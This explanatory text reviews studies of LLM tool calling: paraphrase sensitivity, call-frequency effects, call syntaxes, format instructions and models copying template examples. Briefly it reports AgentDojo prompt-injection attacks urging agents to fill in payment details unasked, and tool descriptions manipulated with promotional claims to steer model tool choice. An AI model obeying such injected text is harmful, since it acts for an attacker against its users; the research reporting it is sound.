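The same scoring problem appears when the expected output is a tool call. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) took 200 test cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, and had a language model rephrase each request. The paraphrases kept the meaning and parameter values, and a manual check of 50 found no errors. The share of correct calls showed a relative drop of 8% to 19%. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, fell from 96.5% to 82.5%.

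Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatches in parameter values. In one case, the original request was for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the paraphrase changed the location to "Miami,FL". The models followed the paraphrase and wrote "Miami, FL", but the benchmark accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor therefore attribute most of the failures to the benchmark.

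A score of 82.5% means 35 failures in 200 cases. If 70% to 90% of these are value mismatches, about 4 to 10 other failures remain, compared with 7 failures of all kinds under the original wording. The paraphrases may therefore have had little effect on how well the model chose tools. Some of the mismatches could still cause problems in practice, because a real weather service might also reject "Miami, FL".

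Adding related tools had a smaller effect but caused more genuine errors. When the average number of tools rose from 2.7 to 5.6, scores fell by 1% to 8%. Models chose the wrong function, made two calls instead of one, or called the right function with wrong values.

### Wording and the decision to call a tool

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran the tools and scored the models' final answers, because checking only the written call cannot show how wording affects those answers. They tested six open models from the Qwen3, Phi, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with five wordings of each question. The questions covered molecules, graphs (networks of connected points), music, financial tables and mathematics.

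Each tool was an ordinary program that gave the same report for a given item under every wording. For molecules and graphs, a single report answered the question directly. For tables and mathematics, the tools returned values or calculations that the model still had to combine. The music tools were in between, since they counted bars almost perfectly but often got the key wrong.

The researchers compared several conditions on the same questions to separate the effect of the tools from the effects of scoring and reasoning. The table shows how the main conditions differed and the mean accuracy of two of the models on molecules.

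| Condition | Procedure | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token read | Take the most probable option letter at the start of the reply | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Fixed readout | Add "ANSWER:" to the prompt and read the letter there | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | Let the model write freely before the answer line | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Plain-text tools | Describe the tools in the prompt and run any calls the model writes | 0.92 | 0.75 |
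| Constant tools | Use the same loop, but return "no information" from every tool | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Supplied report | Put the tool's report in the prompt, with no call needed | 0.99 | 0.98 |

To see how reliably such tests compare two models, they calculated the difference in accuracy between each pair under each wording, then subtracted the lowest difference from the highest. If one model leads by 10 points under one wording and trails by 5 under another, this *pair spread* is at least 15 points.

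The first two conditions test the scoring objection again. Reading the letter at an answer line instead of at the first token cut the median pair spread from 0.25 to 0.05 on graphs but made almost no difference on molecules and music. The scoring method can therefore create sensitivity in one task and have little effect in another, even with the same models.

Tools raised accuracy on molecules but made comparisons between models less stable. The median pair spread was 0.17 with the plain-text tools and 0.02 with the report supplied. Across 15 pairs of models and four ways of writing a molecule, the tools widened the spread in 37 of 60 comparisons and narrowed it in 2, relative to reasoning without tools. With tools, one model in 4 of the 15 pairs led by more than five points under one wording and trailed by more than five under another. This did not happen under the fixed readout or with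 reasoning alone.

#### Why tools made the comparisons less stable

One question shows the cause. Qwen3-8B was asked how many non-hydrogen atoms a molecule contained and had a tool to count them. Under four wordings, it called the tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself, used up its token allowance without calling the tool, and answered incorrectly. When the prompt already contained the report, it answered correctly under all five wordings.

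The tool was equally reliable each time, but the model did not always use it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski express this with a simple identity:

```
accuracy = a0 + c × (a1 − a0)
```

Here, *c* is the call frequency, the share of runs in which the model calls at least one tool. *a1* is its accuracy in those runs, and *a0* is its accuracy in the others. As an invented example, suppose a model is right 45% of the time without a call and 99% of the time with one. If it calls a tool in 95% of runs, its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.54, or about 0.96. If another wording lowers the call frequency to 60%, its accuracy falls to 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.54, or about 0.77. A second model that calls the tool every time under both wordings would keep the same score, so the difference between the two models would change by about 19 points.

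In the real molecule data, models that called a tool were right in 97% to 100% of runs under every wording. Their accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often they called. To measure this across all the domains, the researchers split each change in accuracy into a part due to call frequency and a part due to *a0* and *a1*:

```
call part = ½ × (c − c*) × [(a1 − a0) + (a1* − a0*)]
```

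The starred values are averages over all five wordings. In the invented example, *a0* and *a1* stay the same, so the call part accounts for all 19 points. In the experiment, the call part accounted for 94% of the variation in pair differences for molecules, 75% for graphs and 57% for music, but less than 10% for tables and mathematics.

The identity holds by definition and does not prove that calling caused the higher accuracy, because a model may call tools on different questions from those it answers alone. Supplying the report gives better evidence because it removes the need to call. With the report supplied, the pair spread was not detectably wider than under the fixed readout in any of the 150 comparisons in molecules, graphs and music. Replacing about a quarter of the supplied reports in molecules and graphs with wrong ones lowered accuracy but still did not widen the spread, so the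 result was not simply due to accuracy having reached its maximum.

They also put wrong answers into the reports that models received after a call. This left call frequencies almost unchanged, but the number of widened comparisons among three models fell from 10 of 12 to none as the share of wrong reports rose to 50%. The identity predicts this, because a tool that is often wrong brings *a1* closer to *a0*, so missing a call matters less.

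#### What changes the call frequency

The wordings did not mention tools, but for molecules, graphs and music each one included an instruction about answer format. "Respond with only the option letter" reduced tool calls the most. A model that obeys this literally cannot write a call, so it may skip the tool because it is following the instruction. Qwen2.5-72B, an additional model, called a tool in at most 3% of runs under this wording and in at least 61% under the others. When every wording ended with the same sentence instead of its own format instruction, the model called a tool in every run.

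The instruction explained less for other models. Removing it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's range of call frequencies on graphs from 0.69 to 0.09, but on molecules the ranges for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 stayed above 0.2. Giving the models four times as many tokens made little difference, so they were not missing calls simply because they ran out of tokens. Rejecting the first answer without a call made Qwen3-8B call almost every time, but it helped Phi-4 only partly and Llama hardly at all on molecules.

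The position of the tool description also affected how often models called tools. When the description was moved from the start of the prompt to the system message, Qwen3-8B called a tool on every molecule question under every wording, and Llama-3.1-8B's range of call frequencies widened from 0.22 to 0.52. Meta says that either position gives similar results for Llama 3.1's own JSON format, but this is evidently not true for every way of describing tools.

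*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) shows that the wording of a request can almost eliminate a tool call before the model has written anything. When the prompt contained role instructions, tool schemas and format instructions, Qwen3-8B gave the token that opens a tool call an average probability of 0.85 after neutral requests, which used verbs such as "handle" or "process", and 0.004 after requests for analysis. With the format instructions alone, the probability was close to 1 for both kinds of request. This is not a test of pure paraphrase, because a request for analysis may need a different response.

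Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent. The 4B and 8B models changed how often they made calls depending on the wording, while those from 14B upwards made calls under almost every wording. Size doesn't fully explain consistency, because the older Qwen2.5-72B had the widest range of all. Reasoning also affected Qwen3-8B, which the study normally ran with thinking mode off. Turning it on reduced the share of molecule runs with a call from 84% to 12%.

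The size of the spread also depends on the wordings chosen. Testing five more wordings on three of the models widened the range of a molecule comparison by a median factor of 2.88 under tools and 1.12 under the fixed readout. The experiment therefore shows that wording can change a comparison between models that use tools, but its figures don't estimate how much this happens across all possible wordings.

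### When the native interface helps

In the plain-text loop, models wrote tool calls in a syntax that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had invented and described in the prompt. They repeated the test for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B with each model's native interface, the tool-calling format it was trained on. The table shows how many comparisons had a detectably wider pair spread with tools. The baseline is the fixed readout in the first three domains and reasoning without tools in the other two.

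| Domain | Plain-text tools | Native interface |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Graphs | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Music | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Tables | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Mathematics | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In the molecules domain, all three models called a tool in every run through the native interface, so wording could no longer change their call frequency. The researchers had predicted that the native interface would reduce the widening without removing it, but here it did better than they expected.

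The native interface was less effective where the tools returned only intermediate results. In tables, Mistral-Small-24B's native call frequency ranged from 0.28 to 0.90 across the wordings, and every comparison that remained wider included this model. Its average accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.63, so an interface can improve a model's answers and still leave comparisons unstable. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's call frequency ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 with the native interface but varied by only 0.09 with the plain-text tools.

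Call frequency also explains less in these two domains, because a model can call a tool every time and still choose the wrong one, give it the wrong values or misuse the result. In tables, tools that returned "no information" widened the difference in 32 of 45 comparisons among the six models, while working tools did so in 15. This was partly because four of the models kept calling the uninformative tools until they reached the limit of six calls. Qwen3-8B did this in 44% of table runs even through its native interface.

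The native interface changes the call syntax, the position of the tool definitions and the model's familiarity with the format together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. None of these changes was strictly necessary in molecules, where a second plain-text description of the same tools raised call frequencies to at least 94% for Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B and also left no comparison detectably wider.

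## Controlled comparisons of tool-call syntax

To measure how much tool-call syntax matters, researchers keep the task fixed and change mainly how the model has to write the call or how the prompt presents the tools. A drop in accuracy has three common explanations. The model may have seen little of that syntax in training. The syntax may be familiar, but the model may solve the problem less well while also keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and required fields. Or the format may make the model commit to a call before it has had room to reason. The remedies are, respectively, a more familiar syntax, a simpler schema, and room to reason before the call.

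### How the Berkeley leaderboard judges a call

Many of these experiments take their tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a tool-calling benchmark (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Patil, Mao and colleagues explain that no standard test of tool calling existed before BFCL, partly because it is hard to decide when a call is valid. In BFCL's basic tasks, a program parses the model's call and compares the function and its arguments with a reference answer.

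The fourth version added tests of web search, memory and format sensitivity. G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the team's code repository, dates the announcement to 17 July 2025. The leaderboard reports format sensitivity separately and leaves it out of the total score, so a model that depends heavily on one format can still rank well. People who run the benchmark with other software may not measure format sensitivity. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the manual page for one such program, mentions it in the overview, but none of the 22 subsets listed there tests it.

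BFCL can also present the tools in two ways. In prompt mode, the benchmark writes the tool descriptions into the prompt and parses the model's raw text. In function-calling mode, the serving software does both. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tried both modes with every model that supports them and reported the better result. This is a fair way to measure what a model can do, but readers can't tell from the published score how much worse the model does in the other mode.

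Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, measured how much a BFCL score depends on using the expected call format. They used 300 BFCL cases and a scorer that requires a JSON object with the keys "name" and "arguments". This scorer marks a call wrong if it uses "function_name" instead of "name", even when the function and values are right. They then rescored the same outputs with a scorer that accepts common synonyms for the keys but still rejects a wrong function or a missing argument.

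The choice of scorer could change the conclusion. When the researchers gave Qwen3-14B tips distilled from a larger model's successful calls, its accuracy fell by 11.7 points under the strict scorer but by only 1.0 point under one that accepted synonyms. The tips had mostly led the model to write "function_name", a synonym the strict scorer rejected. Other losses had a different cause and may have been real. Qwen3-32B lost 17 points under both scorers when the prompt contained a specification of BFCL's JSON format.

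A short instruction that stated the expected format, with no advice about choosing tools, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 58.0% to 79.3% and Llama-3.1-70B's by 65 points. Llama therefore scored at most 35% without the instruction, even though it could evidently choose the right functions. The same kind of instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 8 points. On API-Bank, a benchmark that expects calls in square brackets, an instruction to use BFCL's JSON format lowered scores by 19 to 55 points, presumably because the models followed it.

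Most of these figures come from single runs, but effects this large could distort any comparison of syntaxes. If one prompt explains its format more clearly than another, the experiment measures the effect of the explanation as well as the syntax.

### Compact and unfamiliar notations

*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested two notations designed to use fewer tokens than JSON. TOON replaces most brackets and quotation marks with indentation and table-like rows. TRON defines a repeated structure once and then refers to it by name. Both are recent, so they probably appear rarely in training data. The experiment covered four benchmarks and five open-weight model configurations, including Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. Each prompt explained the notation and gave an example of a valid response.

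The design separates reading a notation from writing it. In one condition, the tool schemas and results were in TOON or TRON, but the model wrote its calls in JSON. In the other, the model also had to write its calls in that notation.

Models were usually somewhat less accurate when reading TOON or TRON. Averaged over the four benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1 to 9 points with TOON, depending on the configuration, while the change with TRON ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. Results for a single model could vary much more. Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on part of BFCL when the schemas were in TOON, but it gained 13 points on MCPToolBenchPP, another single-turn benchmark. TOON was equally unfamiliar to the model in both, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain these results. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that shorter schemas reduce clutter in the prompt, but they did not test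 this.

Writing calls was harder for the models. Every configuration lost at least 4 points with TOON, and accuracy on the BFCL tasks that require several calls at once fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. In pilot runs, models also reverted to JSON when the prompt asked for TOON inside a labeled text field. Both results suggest that the models strongly tended to write calls in JSON.

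Parsing failures make the size of this effect hard to interpret. A call with invalid syntax failed even if the model had chosen the right tool, so a score near zero does not mean the models misunderstood the task. In multi-step tasks, each failure also triggered another round of reasoning. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B used 8% more tokens with TOON than with JSON, and 11% more with TRON, although both notations are meant to save tokens.

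With thinking on, Qwen3-32B was as accurate with TOON schemas as with JSON schemas. Turning thinking off lowered its accuracy with TOON schemas by 8 points. When the model also had to write TOON, its accuracy averaged 25% whether thinking was on or off. A model may be able to work out what an unfamiliar schema means but still be unable to write the notation reliably.

#### Before models learn a call format

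The preference for JSON calls seems to come largely from post-training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested models that had not yet been post-trained on the same agent tasks in four formats. One of these, a mixed format, used Markdown for reasoning and background information and XML tags for actions and their results. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt.

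| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5-Base |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0% | 42.0% |

JSON came last for both models. Lack of exposure is an unlikely cause, since JSON is common on the web and in code. In the pure JSON format, the model presumably had to put its reasoning inside the JSON too, whereas in the mixed format it could reason in ordinary text. These figures are a poor guide to how a finished model will perform in its own format, but they suggest that JSON has no natural advantage for tool use.

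Small models may also struggle to read long lists of tools in JSON. According to *TSCG* (2026), models with 4 to 14 billion parameters make the right call at most 49% of the time when the prompt contains more than 15 tools. The paper proposes a program that rewrites tool schemas as compact structured text. But a longer list also contains more wrong tools to choose from, so the low accuracy alone does not show that JSON is the problem.

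Rewriting a schema can also change its content by accident. *K2-Horizon* reports that BFCL single-turn accuracy rose from 74.65% to 76.98% in one evaluation, across six combinations of formats, after its faulty compact schemas were repaired.

### Calls written as short programs

A model that can program can call tools from code instead of writing each call as a separate JSON object. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary JSON calls with short Python scripts on 309 BFCL cases. It tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released from November 2024 to July 2026. For the scripts, the prompt contained a Python module with one function for each tool, and the model wrote code that called those functions.

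Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra gained the most, at 10.6 points each. But the average over all 14 was lower with scripts (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%), because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points. The other 11 averaged 82.3% with scripts and 78.0% with JSON.

All three models wrote a backslash and the letter "n" where a script needed a new line, even though the prompt told them to use real line breaks. Python could not run the result, so the case scored zero whether or not the model had chosen the right function and values.

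The model sent each script as an argument of a native JSON tool call named `execute`, so the experiment compares a JSON call with a program inside a JSON call. The line-break fault arises where the script is embedded in the JSON.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the success of scripts depends on a model's generation. The newest models in their test support this, but GPT-5.4-mini had the fault while the older GPT-5-nano did not. The JSON scores are also odd. GPT-4o scored 81.9% and GPT-5.6-Sol only 72.2%, but the older model is unlikely to be that much better at choosing tools. Something about the scoring or the way newer models respond may have lowered their JSON results, in which case some of their gain from scripts would not be due to the syntax.

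Scripts had a clearer advantage when a task required a very large number of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made all the required JSON calls in tasks that needed up to 70, but failed every task that needed 100. It completed all of those tasks when it used a script, which can make the calls in a loop. GPT-5.6-Sol handled 100 JSON calls without trouble, so the limit seems to come from particular models rather than from JSON.

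The results for chains, in which each call depends on the one before, are less useful in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% to 96.2% with scripts, but the test functions only returned the arguments they received, so the model had to work out the intermediate values itself, for example by calculating a circle's circumference in its script. It could not work out a weather report or a customer's account balance this way.

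### Tool choices written in prose

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) moves further from JSON by prompting a model to think briefly and then list every available tool, with "YES" or "NO" after each name. A simple parser reads the list and runs the chosen tools, and a separate step writes the reply to the user.

The comparison with native tool calling covered 6,400 trials with ten models, using invented messages to a customer service agent and a mental health support agent. Average accuracy rose from 69.1% with native tool calling to 87.5% with the alternative. Open-weight models improved from 58.7% to 84.8%, and closed models from 79.6% to 90.2%. The gain was about 6 percentage points for GPT-5 and 50 for Kimi K2.

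Much more than the syntax changed. The model had a line for thinking, had to give a verdict on every tool, and did not have to answer the user in the same step. The tools also took no arguments, which is where most errors occurred in Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's test of paraphrases. Johnson and colleagues discuss several of these differences as possible causes of the gain, but their experiment cannot separate the effects.

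The scoring probably favoured the list as well. A trial counted as correct only if a single response selected exactly the right set of tools, and 14 of the 32 messages required more than one. With native tool calling, a model might sensibly call one tool and wait for the result before calling the next, but that would count as a failure. With the list, the model had to give all its verdicts at once. The open-weight models also ran on one hosting service, and the results do not separate parsing failures from wrong choices. Kimi K2 scored 40% with native calls, which is low enough to suggest that a fault in the template or parser could have contributed.

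The gain shrank from 21.2 points to 15.4 when another model reworded the prompts and tool descriptions, so it does not depend entirely on carefully tuned prompts. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the whole procedure helped 2025 models with simple tool selection, but much weaker evidence that prose is a better syntax than JSON. Models with more training in tool calls may gain less, as the closed models did.

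### Effort spent on the format and room to reason

Hard reasoning problems help separate the other two explanations because an experimenter can vary how much the model writes before it submits an answer. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that a request for structured output made every open-weight model it tested worse at reasoning and writing, while recent closed models declined little or not at all. Most of the loss came from the request in the prompt, since forcing the output to follow a grammar added little to it. The models recovered most of their accuracy if they could reason or write a free-form answer first.

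Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, compared four prompts on 100 hard competition math problems. One only asked the model to think step by step. Two required a long JSON or XML structure with fields for the known values, the approach, the checked steps and the answer. The fourth asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the structure from that of a longer, more demanding prompt.

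| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

Parsing failures do not explain these losses, since Fan found none and the scorer could fall back on the last number in the response. Unfamiliarity with one syntax is also an unlikely cause, because JSON and XML had similar effects.

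Haiku lost accuracy with the JSON structure mostly because it ran out of tokens. 49% of its responses reached the 2,048-token limit, and nearly all of those were wrong. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy to 84.0%, less than 5 points below free reasoning. A developer who saw only the first result might have replaced the format instead of raising the limit.

GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped. The model typically wrote more tokens with the JSON structure than without it, so shorter output does not explain its lower accuracy. This is the best evidence in these studies that complying with a format can itself interfere with solving a problem, but the long structure also determined how the model organised its reasoning, which may have done more harm than the brackets and quotation marks. With a short JSON schema containing a single reasoning field, GPT-4o-mini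 scored 58.3%, close to the 59.0% it scored without a schema in the same experiment.

#### When the format leaves no room to reason

Removing the reasoning field, so that the schema contained only the answer, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.3% to 17.0%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell further, from 60% to 10%, when Fan forced it to submit its answer through a function call and it wrote the arguments without reasoning first.

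The function-call syntax was not the main obstacle. When GPT-4o-mini could reason in one turn and submit its answer through the tool in the next, it scored 59%. When tool use was optional, it called the tool on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o, which often wrote its reasoning and a call in the same response, also did about as well as with free reasoning. Forcing a call on a hard problem can therefore make a model lose most of its accuracy.

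A request for the weather in Casablanca takes little reasoning, so a forced call should do less harm there. In Fan's experiment, the tool only received the final answer and didn't help the model find it. The 10% therefore applies when a model has to solve a difficult problem inside the arguments of a call, and is not a typical error rate for tool use.

It is unclear how much of this applies to stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON on a harder set of competition problems, but the difference was 7 problems out of 133 and could be due to chance. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before responding, it scored 94.7% in JSON.

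Sonnet 4.6's apparent immunity to format effects is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the test with the long JSON schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run, while its other scores stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. Whatever the cause, it seems to have affected only the most demanding format, so a strong model may be more sensitive to format than the table suggests.

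#### Reasoning before an ordinary tool call

In *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates*, Dang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning first also helps with ordinary function calls. They compared an immediate call, free reasoning before the call, and a seven-step template that included checking which functions are relevant and converting values to the right type. The table shows BFCL scores for five of the models.

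| Model | Immediate call | Free reasoning | Seven-step template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 71.5% | 75.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58.9% | 65.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.3% | 62.3% | 73.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.6% | 48.9% | 46.9% |

The benefits were much smaller than in mathematics, and two models did worse. Dang and colleagues suggest that Qwen did worse because its training had taught it to make calls directly and reasoning disrupted that pattern, and that Mistral-7B had trouble following the template. But on Nexus, another function-calling benchmark, free reasoning raised Mistral-7B's score from 9.1% to 22.3%.

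When a model has had little training in reasoning before a tool call, the extra reasoning may therefore help it while the unfamiliar layout hurts it. These are older models, and this conflict should be weaker in newer ones whose training includes reasoning before tool calls.

### Format instructions inside parameter descriptions

A tool schema can contain its own format instructions. For example, the description of a location parameter might ask for a city and a country. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reports that models often supplied a correct value in the wrong form, such as a city without its country. The researchers added a system prompt instruction telling the model to match the format of the examples in the function definition.

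Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, built the IFEval-FC benchmark to test whether models follow rules written in parameter descriptions. Each of its 750 cases has one function, a user request and a rule for one parameter's value, such as using a certain number of commas, including a particular word or putting the value in quotation marks. A program checks whether the model followed the rule. The requests were based on versions of the functions without the rules, so the model itself has to adapt the user's text to fit them.

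No model scored above 80% overall. Averaged over the 15 kinds of rule in the results, OpenAI's o4-mini scored close to 80% and Claude Opus 4.1 about 67%. Scores varied greatly from rule to rule. Opus 4.1 followed every rule about titles but only 8% of those about spacing. o4-mini scored 98% on spacing but zero when the value itself had to be valid JSON. A score of zero from an otherwise capable model looks systematic. It may involve the difficulty of writing JSON inside JSON, or a mismatch between the values the model writes and those the checker accepts as valid.

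Extended thinking helped Opus 4.1 follow some rules that require counting. It improved from 28% to 54% on rules about how often a letter appears and from 52% to 78% on rules about the number of commas, but did not improve on rules about the number of words in capitals. Lack of room to reason is therefore only part of the problem.

IFEval-FC does not show that putting these instructions in a schema makes models less likely to follow them, because it does not test the same rules in the user's message. Skripko also removed kinds of rule that most models followed easily and tasks that were too easy for the screening models, so models fail more often on the benchmark than they would with an ordinary schema.

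The benchmark's system message also told the models to always call a function and never ask for clarification. Skripko added this because recent Claude models, including Opus 4.1, often asked about uncertain details instead of making a call. In a real application, such a question might be more useful than a guess. The newest models tested did much better than their predecessors, so models from late 2026 would probably score higher.

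## When models copy the examples in a template

Many templates teach a call format by showing the model a call. Llama 3.1's function-tag prompt, in the version that Together AI publishes, contains this one:

```
‹function=example_function_name›{"example_name": "example_value"}‹/function›
```

The model should keep the tag and the braces and replace the rest, but nothing in the string marks which parts are fixed. On the same page, the description of the weather tool's location parameter ends with a second example, "e.g. San Francisco, CA". If a model copies `example_value` into a call, the weather service will probably return an error, but if it copies San Francisco, the call works and the user gets the weather for the wrong city.

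### How an example ends up in a call

When a model writes a function call, it tends to be more likely to produce a string that is already in the prompt, because names and phrases often recur in real documents. Some attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier text, strengthen this tendency. These heads, called induction heads, match the current token to an earlier occurrence and make the token that followed it there more likely.

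Copying from the prompt is mostly useful in a tool call. It helps the model reproduce the tag and the braces, and take "Casablanca" from the user's question. But once the model has written `‹function=`, the same mechanism favours `example_function_name`, which followed those characters in the example. Normally the rest of the model outweighs this, because training has taught it to write the name of a real tool.

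A model is most likely to copy an example value when the prompt contains no better one. If a user asks "What's the weather like?", the example location, San Francisco, may be the only place name in the prompt. Together AI's prompt adds to the problem with the rule "Required parameters MUST be specified". Another rule has the model answer normally if no function is available, but no rule covers what to do when a suitable function is available and a required value is missing. With grammar-constrained decoding, if the grammar requires a location, a model that has started a call has to write some string there.

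### Four errors that look alike

| What the model copies | Text in the prompt | Request | Faulty call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | `example_value` | Weather, no city given | Location is "example_value" |
| Realistic value | "e.g. San Francisco, CA" | Weather, no city given | Location is "San Francisco, CA" |
| Structure | An example with two calls, or with every optional field filled in | Weather in Casablanca | An extra call, or an argument nobody asked for |
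| Schema default | Default unit is Celsius | Casablanca in Fahrenheit | Unit is "celsius" |

Software can catch a copied placeholder by searching for that exact string, but checking the schema won't catch a copied "San Francisco", because any city is a valid location.

Structural errors are harder to define because the model is supposed to copy the example's structure. In Together AI's demonstration, the model answers a question about Tokyo with the location "Tokyo, Japan". The parameter description asks for a city and state, so the model seems to have adapted the pattern of "San Francisco, CA" sensibly. In Meta's music demonstration, the model wrote the integer 5 as the string "5". It may have copied the quotation marks around `example_value`, but one output can't show whether that was the cause. Models also don't always copy the number of calls. The prompt in Meta's *Llama 3.3* illustrates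 the format with two functions, `func1` and `func2`, but the reply shown there contains a single call.

The same page shows a model overriding a schema default. The optional parameter `special` defaults to "none", but the model fills in "black". If it had used the default, the call would still have been valid but would have lost that detail.

Often, though, the default is right. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied FC-RewardBench, a set of 630 single-turn requests, each with one correct call and one wrong call. They found that 77% of values that matched only a default in the schema were correct, compared with 75% of values that appeared in the conversation. Half of the calls in this benchmark are wrong by design, so the 23% of default values that were wrong is not a normal error rate. But the comparison suggests that a default is no more likely to be wrong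 than a value the user mentioned.

### Reports of copied values

Direct evidence that models copy example values into tool calls is anecdotal at best. The experiments on wording and call syntax did not count copied values, and the demonstrations above show at most that models copy a pattern.

Llama-3.3-70B completed more AgentDojo tasks after Meta-SecAlign's defensive training than before. Chen and colleagues inspected the logs and found that training had removed two kinds of failure. The original model sometimes produced no executable tool call, and sometimes it repeated or restarted its calls. They could not identify the cause, partly because Meta has not disclosed how it post-trained the model. Three other models showed no such improvement.

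Neither failure is evidence of copying. The first category could include copied examples, since software can't execute a call to `example_function_name`, but Chen and colleagues don't report any such call. The logs are public, so a text search could show whether models copied placeholders. A search for realistic example values would be less conclusive, because the same value might also be in the user's request or a tool result.

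AgentDojo, the benchmark of Debenedetti and colleagues, may also show less copying than other settings because the system message in its published runs includes an instruction not to make assumptions about function values. Some of the attacks contain the opposite instruction, to fill in missing payment details without asking, so an agent that readily supplies missing values could be easier to attack than one that stops to ask.

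An odd result can also look like a copied value but have another cause. Together AI's page gives the weather in Casablanca as 87 degrees and sunny, but its JavaScript weather function returns that text only for Philadelphia and would return "Weather is unknown" for Casablanca. The model can't have copied "Philadelphia" from the prompt, because the name appears only in the function's code, which the model never receives. More likely, the page combines code and output from different versions.

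Benchmarks with missing parameters come closer to the conditions needed to test for copying. The Berkeley leaderboard includes conversations in which the user initially leaves out a value that a tool needs, and the model should wait or ask for it. A model that makes the call anyway fails whether it invented the value or copied it, so these cases measure how often models fill in missing values but not where the values came from.

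### Usage examples and the choice of tool

Examples can also influence which tool a model chooses. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They took single-tool tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and added a second tool with the same interface. The two tools differed only in a number at the end of their names and in their descriptions, one of which included a usage example written by GPT-4o. They tested each of 258 tasks with the tools in both orders and counted how often a model used each tool with correct arguments.

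| Model | Tool with example | Tool without example | At least one tool used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.3% | 41.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 29.3% | 76.0% |

Averaged over ten models and a larger set of tasks, the figures were 53.2% with an example and 31.5% without. An example also makes a description longer, and models slightly preferred longer descriptions even when they contained no example. But a description with an example beat one that was merely longer, 49.5% to 33.2%, so length probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

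For Qwen2.5-7B, the order of the tools mattered more than the example, so both orders had to be tested. When the two tools had identical descriptions, the model used the first correctly in 76.7% of cases and never used the second. If it always chose the tool with the example when that tool came first, the figures in the table imply that it chose that tool in only about 17% of cases when it came second.

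With identical descriptions and no added example, the figures corresponding to the table's last column were 81.0% for GPT-4.1 and 76.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, so adding an example barely changed how often the models got the arguments right. The example could have corrected some errors and caused others, but there is no sign of widespread copying. However, the tasks gave the models little reason to copy, because they come from a category in which the model is expected to make a call and the request normally supplies the values it needs.

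Models' preference for tools with examples matters when tools come from different developers, because a developer can add examples to make a tool more popular without improving it. Promotional claims increased use much more than examples did. When one description ended by claiming that the tool was the most effective and that models should call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the tool with the unedited description in 10.5%.

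### How to measure the copy rate

To tell copying from guessing, an experimenter can change the example value and keep everything else the same. Suppose the request is "What's the weather like?" and the example call in the template has Paris as its location. The experimenter runs this prompt many times, replaces Paris with Oslo, and runs it again. The *copy rate* of a value is then:

```
copy rate = share of runs that output the value when it is the example
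          − share of runs that output it when another value is the example
```

Here are some invented results from 200 runs with each example:

| Example in the template | Calls for Paris | Calls for Oslo | Calls for other cities | No call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
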